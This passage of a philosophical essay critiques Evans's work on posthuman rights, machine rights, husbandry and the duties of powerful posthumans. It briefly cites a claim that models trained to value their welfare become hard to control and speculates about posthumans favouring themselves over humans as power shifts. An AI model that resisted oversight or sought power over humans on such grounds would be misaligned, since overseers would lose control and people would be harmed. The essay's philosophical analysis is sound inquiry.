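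Each hand brings her rights in a different domain. A Transhumanist Association gives her privileges for developing the chip and for daring to implant it in herself. Her church gives her others because of the stigma, including the right to be behind its neon iconostasis, the screen of icons in front of the altar in an Orthodox church. Other women in this church do not have that right. The table adds the distinction between liberties and claims, and the idea of a power, the ability to change what other people must do. Evans labels only the church rights as being, doing or having, so the table applies his definitions to label the Association's privileges.

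| Right | Domain | Dimension | Liberty, claim or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call meetings to order and sanction members | Association | Doing | Power over the members |
| Smoke in the boys' room | Association | Doing | Liberty |
| Take Association money for conferences abroad | Association | Having | Claim on the Association |
| Lead prayer | Church | Doing | Liberty, perhaps with some power over the service |
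| Own and wear a liturgical vestment | Church | Having | Claim to keep it and liberty to wear it |
| Be behind the neon iconostasis | Church | Being | Liberty that other women there lack |

Evans describes the Association rights as compositions of silicon, bravery, willfulness and ingenuity, and the church rights as compositions of grace, sex, prayer and blood. The example shows that one person can have different rights in two places on the same afternoon, and that a physical object can matter to a right without being sufficient for it. The chip alone gives her only abilities. A burglar with the same chip could open the same locks but would have no right to chair a meeting.

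Evans says that we do not know whether her rights in the church will change if the stigma disappears. She might keep her office if the church saw the wound as a sign that God had chosen her, but she would lose it if the church required her to keep bearing the wound. If the chip broke, she would probably keep her position in the Association, since it rewarded what she had already done.

The idea of composition is limited because a list of a right's ingredients doesn't show which of them must remain for the right to continue. To know that, we need the rules of the domain, and the church in the story may not have decided on any.

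### Universal rights and local access

The core claim of *Posthuman Rights*, according to its abstract, is that rights may be universal and constant, but people can reach them only "within a matrix of relative cultural dimensions". Evans expects the same for posthumans, whose first domains will be human. Evans expects them to have civil rights to the extent that the society around them can recognise their humanity and would give those rights to a human.

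The claim depends on a difference between having a right and having access to it. The difference is clear for some rights. If a government closes every newspaper, its citizens still have a right to express their opinions, which is why they can object to the closures. Evans also quotes Isaiah Berlin's remark that offering political rights to people who are starving and illiterate mocks their condition. He concludes that the hungry and the ill cannot use rights until somebody has fed or treated them, which implies that they could have rights they cannot yet use.

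The difference is much harder to find in the church. Before the stigma appeared, the woman had no right to go behind the iconostasis. The church created that right when it accepted her. A sexton might still lock her out by mistake, so even here she could have the right without being able to use it, but she could not have it without the church's recognition.

Evans could best reply by limiting the core claim to natural rights. On this view, natural rights exist everywhere and a culture makes them usable by recognising them, while the right to wear a vestment exists only where some church has granted it. His phrase "as we experience them" supports this reading, because it allows a natural right to exist apart from the composition through which people encounter it. But the claim would then be less surprising, because most people who believe in universal rights already accept that citizens need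 courts, customs and cooperative neighbours to enjoy them.

Even the limited claim has exceptions. A castaway alone on an island can drink from a stream and say what she likes without any culture to give her access. Evans allows that the 3Rs do not necessarily depend on relationships with other people in a community. He could answer that the castaway is exercising liberties, and that her claim-rights against other people will be of no use until someone else arrives. This seems right, but it would limit his core claim to claim-rights, which is narrower than what he wrote.

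A second difficulty comes from the word "wrongly". Evans imagines a posthuman so altered by machinery that she cannot move or communicate and smells strongly of pickled fish. Society, he says, may "(wrongly)" deny her the right to run for public office, and may do so legally, illegally or "alegally", through social pressure or violence. If the denial is illegal, the wrong is easy to explain because society is breaking its own rules. If a mob keeps her off the ballot, it is stopping her from using a legal right she still has. A legal denial is harder to explain as a wrong, because if the law itself excludes her and civil rights depend on the domain, she seems to have no civil right for anyone to violate.

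Evans can answer, with Paine, that if natural rights are the foundation of civil rights, a country's laws can fail to respect natural rights, and "wrongly" refers to that failure. But he would need to say which natural right supports standing for election, and he does not. Evans also has a less demanding answer. He says that posthumans will have civil rights where a human would have them, so a society that lets humans stand for office needs a relevant reason to exclude a posthuman. Her smell is not a relevant reason, but her inability to communicate might be, since an official who can neither speak nor signal could not do the job, although a device could perhaps solve the problem. The example would have been clearer with only the fish.

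Neither answer works if she has civil rights only when society recognises her humanity, because a society could then avoid wronging her by failing to recognise her. It is better to read Evans as predicting which posthumans will get civil rights, and to treat which ones ought to get them as a separate question. He does not always separate the two himself. In his next example, a gay posthuman may be unable to marry legally in her Persian village, which he attributes to her being gay, not to her being a cyborg. He does not say whether the village is wrong. On Paine's view it could be, but if civil rights are whatever a domain grants, the village is not wrong.

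The third problem concerns natural rights. Evans says that posthumans "certainly" have them, even if they are more animal or machine than human, but that these rights come under threat if posthumans become too alien for humans to comprehend. He adds that posthumans must not become more alien to us than animals or machines are. If he means that an incomprehensible being loses its natural rights, then those rights are not universal. They would also depend on the observer. If one group of humans learned to understand a posthuman and another did not, the same being would both have and lack a natural right to exist.

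A more charitable reading is that "threatened" means in danger of violation. A tyrant threatens people's rights without removing them, and humans who could not comprehend a posthuman might well treat it badly. This reading fits Evans's statement that humans must recognise posthumans' rights, and his view that people can be mistaken about which natural rights exist. It also makes his warning about becoming too alien practical advice, though the advice is hard to follow, because the further a posthuman's capacities exceed ours, the less likely we are to understand it. The advice also places the burden on posthumans, even though humans would be the ones violating their rights.

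An IEET statement that Evans quoted in the war paper could supply a better standard. It would protect the rights of "all sentient beings" to augment themselves. Sentience, the capacity to feel, does not depend on whether humans find a being familiar, so a right based on it could be universal in the sense that Evans wants. Humans might find it very hard to tell whether a very strange posthuman was sentient, but a sentient posthuman would keep its right even if they wrongly decided it was not.

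## Rights for machines and the duties of posthumans

In *Posthuman Rights*, Evans treats computers as tools that share "some essential qualities with wheels and hammers", even when they imitate somebody. His example is Hatsune Miku, a Japanese pop star made up of voice-synthesis software and an animated figure. He concludes that computers have no rights in any domain "so long as they are merely machines", because people do not consciously engage with them as agents or social actors. He does not use a standard based on sentience here, though one would apply to computers as well as to cyborgs.

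The word "consciously" here describes the people, not the computers. Evans had in mind expert systems and the neural networks of the time, which he calls low-level. He does not ask whether any of them could feel or want anything.

### Computers as tools

Evans's argument depends on the unstated premise that only things people engage with as agents can have rights. This is plausible for some civil rights, since a club can hardly give a vote to a member nobody has noticed. But Evans says "any domain", which includes the natural rights he takes to be universal. Enslaved people kept their natural rights even though many slaveholders treated them as equipment.

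Engagement is not sufficient either. Miku performs to large crowds, and in 2018 a man in Tokyo held a wedding ceremony with her. He plainly related to her as more than a tool. If the company behind the software had shut it down, he would have suffered, but there is no reason to think she would have.

Evans would do better to treat engagement as evidence. People who live with a dog notice that it wants things, which they don't notice about a hammer. But this evidence can mislead, because people can ignore a being that suffers or grow fond of one that doesn't. Evans would then have to say what engagement is evidence of, and he offers no test of consciousness, sentience or agency. The comparison with wheels and hammers can't replace such a test, since a human heart shares essential qualities with a pump and nobody infers from this that its owner is merely a machine.

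Evans himself supplies some of the best objections. From Haraway's discussion of the philosopher Jacques Derrida, he takes the convention that people can murder only humans and merely kill everything else, and that only humans respond while other creatures react. Evans suspects that people adopt this definition after the fact, to cope with feeling empathy for animals to which they grant no rights. He adds that people are less squeamish about robots. That may explain why it is easy to deny machines rights, but it does not justify doing so. If a definition is suspect because it conveniently excludes animals, the same suspicion should apply when it excludes machines.

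He also asks, without answering, whether anything that exists has a right to go on existing, or whether it must first be more than a "thing". If everything had a claim to continued existence, scrapping a rusty hammer would violate its rights, which is hard to believe. A mere liberty to exist would not protect the hammer from anyone. So a right that protects its holder probably does depend on being more than a thing, and Evans would again need to say what "more" means.

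Evans acknowledges that actor-network theory conflicts with his conclusion, since it places wheels, hammers, artificial intelligences and humans in one network and treats them all as social actors. A speed bump is an actor in this sense because it changes how people drive, but removing a speed bump does not wrong it. The theory therefore undermines Evans's stated reason for denying rights to machines, that they are not social actors, without giving any reason to grant them rights.

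He does not mean the denial to be permanent. He writes that people will have to "wrangle with" recognising the rights of artificial life forms, and he ends the paper hoping for a better understanding of rights and responsibilities among posthumans, humans, animals and machines. He doesn't say how anyone would know that a particular machine had stopped being "merely" a machine.

The Transhumanist Bill of Rights comes closer to an answer. The American transhumanist Zoltan Istvan published the first version in December 2015, some months after Evans finished his paper. According to *An Evaluation of Transhumanist Bill of Rights From Current and Future Perspective*, the Bill mainly covers "sentient entities", which include humans (genetically modified or not), cyborgs, digital intelligences, and animals or plants enhanced to think intelligently. The Bill therefore covers a digital intelligence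 because of what it is, even if every user regards it as a tool.

The list does not quite match its heading, because most of the entries concern sapience, or intelligence, rather than feeling. An ordinary hen can presumably feel pain, but the list includes only animals that have become more intelligent. Evans allows natural rights to animals as they are, so he grants more to hens than the Bill does, and less to computers. The Bill also does not solve the practical problem of finding out which digital intelligences are sentient.

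The AI systems of 2026 are a harder case for the condition about engagement than anything Evans discussed. Applying it to them tests his argument and does not report his opinion. Many people now give these systems tasks and argue with them much as they would with a colleague, which looks like conscious engagement with an agent. On Evans's condition, the models may therefore already have stopped being mere machines. Business Standard reported that in October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, while saying it was highly uncertain whether they had moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he also thinks protecting their welfare is very dangerous, because models that learn in training that their welfare matters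 will be very hard to control. Anthropic and Suleyman could agree about how people engage with the models and still disagree about whether cruelty can hurt them. Evans's condition does not help settle that disagreement, though a reliable test of sentience would if one existed.

### Two kinds of posthuman

Evans's wavering about machines may come partly from the word "posthuman". In the 2015 paper he uses Bostrom's sense of the word for the beings he discusses, but he draws on Latour and Haraway, whose work belongs to posthumanism in the other sense, the study of how humans relate to non-humans, which already includes computers. Computers fit awkwardly into Bostrom's definition, however capable they become, because they were never human.

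In *Review of On Trans-humanism*, Evans (2022) discussed *On Transhumanism*, in which the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner traced the origins of transhumanist ideas, and which appeared in English in 2020. Evans found the book a productive way into a field that seldom examines its own roots, but criticised Sorgner for paying too little attention to posthuman and ecological ways of thinking. He also suggested a separate name for the being that comes after the transhuman, either "post-transhuman" or "posthuman" with a superscript T. The journal left out the T, so the printed sentence offered plain "posthuman" as the new name. The record in his university's repository carries a correction.

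His other work since 2015 has mostly concerned non-humans of the kinds that posthumanists study. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a 2019 paper on J.R.R. Tolkien's fictional world, where mountains and rivers are often alive or conscious. In his 2025 summary of the dissertation on chaos magic, Evans adds "programmed sigil servitors" to the spirits and gods that magicians communicate with. A servitor is roughly a spirit that a magician makes to do a job. He does not mention computers, but a servitor seems similar to one because it is made to carry out instructions.

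The summary also provides a counterexample to the 2015 condition. Evans treated his Tarot cards as agents, consciously engaging with them in the way he had said people do not engage with computers, yet few readers will conclude that the cards have rights. Evans need not conclude it either, because the respect he wants for non-humans can be appropriate where there is no right, just as a reader can handle an old book with care without believing that the book has a right to it.

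### Recognition before responsibility

Evans expects people to argue more about what posthumans owe to others as posthumans become more powerful. He thinks humans must recognise the rights of posthumans whether or not posthumans have responsibilities toward humans. In his view, posthumans can have civil responsibilities only after humans have acknowledged their natural and civil rights. This seems fair as a rule for governments. A state that taxed and drafted posthumans but barred them from its courts would have little ground for complaint if they stopped cooperating.

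He then pairs rights with responsibilities in every domain except natural rights, and calls the combination "R3Rs". He says no creature, whether a man, a cyborg or a cat, is responsible in general for being, doing or having, but any of them who became a deacon would have duties in their church.

Under these two claims, a posthuman that humans refuse to recognise has no civil responsibilities, and Evans says that there are no natural ones, so it would apparently do nothing wrong by killing the people who refused. Evans is unlikely to want this result. It also conflicts with a natural right to exist, if that right is a claim, because a claim not to be killed requires others to have a duty not to kill. Without natural duties, natural rights would be only liberties, which would not protect anyone from being killed.

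There is no gap if Evans means only that nobody has to justify existing, which is reasonable and leaves room for a natural duty not to destroy others. Posthumans would then owe duties such as paying tax or serving on a jury only once they were recognized, but the duty not to kill would apply to them from the start.

### Husbandry

Evans describes what the powerful owe as husbandry, in an old sense much wider than breeding livestock. The word goes back to the Old Norse *husbondi*, the master or manager of a house, who has both a right and a responsibility to care for the household, its land and everyone who lives there. A good husband also makes things increase, like the man Jonathan Swift praised for growing two ears of corn where one had grown before. But this increase must not bring misery, and Evans notes that producing more hens more efficiently does not help hens to thrive.

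Evans gives the example of his father, who had three acres. His father was responsible to the neighbours for not fouling the land, to the uncles for helping to cut firewood in the summer, and to the forest for not cutting too many trees. The duty to the forest also served the family, since they would need firewood again the next year. Evans calls this a composition of responsibilities, probably always slightly out of balance, and wonders whether it tends to right itself, as Adam Smith might have said.

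Rights mostly specify what other people must not do or must provide, whereas someone practicing husbandry has to notice how the whole place is doing. Husbandry also allows for duties toward things that may have no rights, such as the forest. A person might likewise have a responsibility to look after a machine, even if Evans is correct that it has no rights in any domain.

The example is less reassuring as a model for posthumans. Evans's father needed the trees, and the neighbours could complain if he polluted their land. A posthuman might need nothing from humans and have no neighbour strong enough to object. The self-correction that Evans borrows from Smith depends on people having something to offer one another, so it would weaken as the difference in power grew.

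A master of a house also decides which hens to eat. Evans expects a good husband to rely on thrift and work, but adds fairness and loyalty only with a "maybe". It is hard to see why he hedges, since a thrifty and hard-working farmer can run a flourishing farm that is very bad for some of its animals, and without fairness the model does not rule this out.

Evans illustrates the danger by asking readers to imagine that posthumans have full civil rights and regard humans as humans regard animals. People think it right to leash a dog to keep it out of traffic, but he says it would be wrong to leash a human or a god, or to let gods leash humans. He does not explain the difference, and his scenario needs an explanation. If an owner may leash a dog because the owner understands cars and the dog does not, a posthuman could make the same argument for restraining humans when only posthumans understand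 a danger.

The best answer is probably that what matters is whether someone can understand a risk and decide whether to take it, not how large the gap in intelligence is. A dog cannot do this with traffic, but most adult humans can, even when the person warning them is far more intelligent. Doctors know much more than their patients about surgery, and patients may still refuse an operation. On this account, a posthuman who saw a danger should tell people about it and let them choose. Some dangers might be impossible for any human to understand even in outline, or one person's choice might bring them on everybody else. These cases are harder, but they would justify at most a few specific restraints, not a general right to keep humans as pets.

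### The superhero problem

The powerful can also show too much restraint, a fault Evans had written about in his 2014 essay on superheroes. The X-Men could remove corrupt rulers, and Cyclops, who fires beams from his eyes, could end a naval blockade in ten minutes, but they hold back. Evans compares their caution to the conservatism of Edmund Burke, who saw society as a contract between the dead, the living and those not yet born. Someone who takes that view will hesitate to overturn even bad institutions.

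The essay implies that being able to prevent a great evil easily is itself a reason to prevent it. When Superman tells his enemy Lex Luthor that Luthor could have saved the world years ago if it had mattered to him, Evans asks whether Superman is accusing himself too. In 2015 Evans applied this idea to posthumans, predicting that people would be "wonderstruck" when a posthuman Superman failed to feed the hungry.

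The villains show what can go wrong with the opposite policy. In Alan Moore's *Watchmen*, Ozymandias inflicts horror on innocent civilians to keep the Cold War from becoming open war. Evans objects that the High Evolutionary would transform humanity without its permission, which suggests dividing the cases by whose consent is needed. A posthuman who feeds people who want food has their consent, and one who stops a trafficker does not need the trafficker's. Changing everyone's biology would need everyone's consent, which would be nearly impossible to get. Removing a dictator falls in between, because the citizens may want him gone but not want an invulnerable foreigner to decide what happens next.

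The comics are very weak evidence of how posthumans would behave. Evans grants that writers keep social problems unsolved for the sake of drama and sales, then sets this aside to look for an explanation inside the stories. But his main exception to the pattern supports the commercial explanation. Warren Ellis's *Planetary* ends once its heroes have won world-changing technology and can finally build a better world. Evans contrasts it with the long-running corporate titles, whose heroes can never cause lasting political change. Superman has to leave the world roughly as he found it so that the series can continue, and a posthuman would not have that reason. Evans similarly says that people who gain such powers will have no "dramatic tension" to stop them from improving things, and he urges them to keep examining their intentions.

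### Adults from the first moment

Evans describes the posthuman as humanity's child, but one that will be "immediately adult", with adult rights and responsibilities from the moment it exists. Without that qualification, humans might claim a parent's authority over posthumans and keep them as wards for a very long time. Evans also says that posthumans are not humanity's property in the way that hens have become.

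Whether the claim is true depends on how the posthuman comes about. A forty-year-old woman who gradually enhances herself is already an adult with rights. She keeps those rights, and no new person appears when her capacities pass some threshold, so the claim is correct in her case but adds little.

It is much less plausible for a being that somebody builds or grows from nothing. On its first day, such a being might reason better than any human and still not know what a promise is or which of the people talking to it are lying. Like the newcomers in Evans's 2011 book on virtual worlds, it would depend on others to teach it how things work. Its intelligence would let it learn faster, perhaps in hours, but people would also need time to find out whether they could trust it.

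The claim also conflicts with his rule about recognition. If posthumans have civil responsibilities only once humans have acknowledged their rights, a new posthuman cannot have adult responsibilities in its first moment unless a legislature has already recognised its rights. Evans could call for such a law, which would be easier to defend if it separated protection from authority. Newborn babies have a right not to be killed, and a new posthuman could have the same protection at once without being treated as an adult. It could get a licence to fly aircraft or a seat in parliament later, once it had shown that it could be trusted with them.

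The waiting period would have to be short and the conditions clear, because the balance of power may shift. Evans expects relations between humans and posthumans to favour humans heavily at first. If posthumans grow in number or influence, they may come to favour themselves at humans' expense, much as humans now do with animals. They might also create new domains and limit other people's rights there. Evans imagines one of them announcing that he is King of the Moon and that everyone else is his butler. He therefore thinks it vital to define a domain of posthuman rights carefully. But a definition that humans write while they are stronger will bind posthumans later only if posthumans choose to keep to it. Someone who became posthuman gradually, with human friends and a long habit of obeying the same laws, would probably have more reason to do so than a being that humans had made and then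 kept waiting for its rights.
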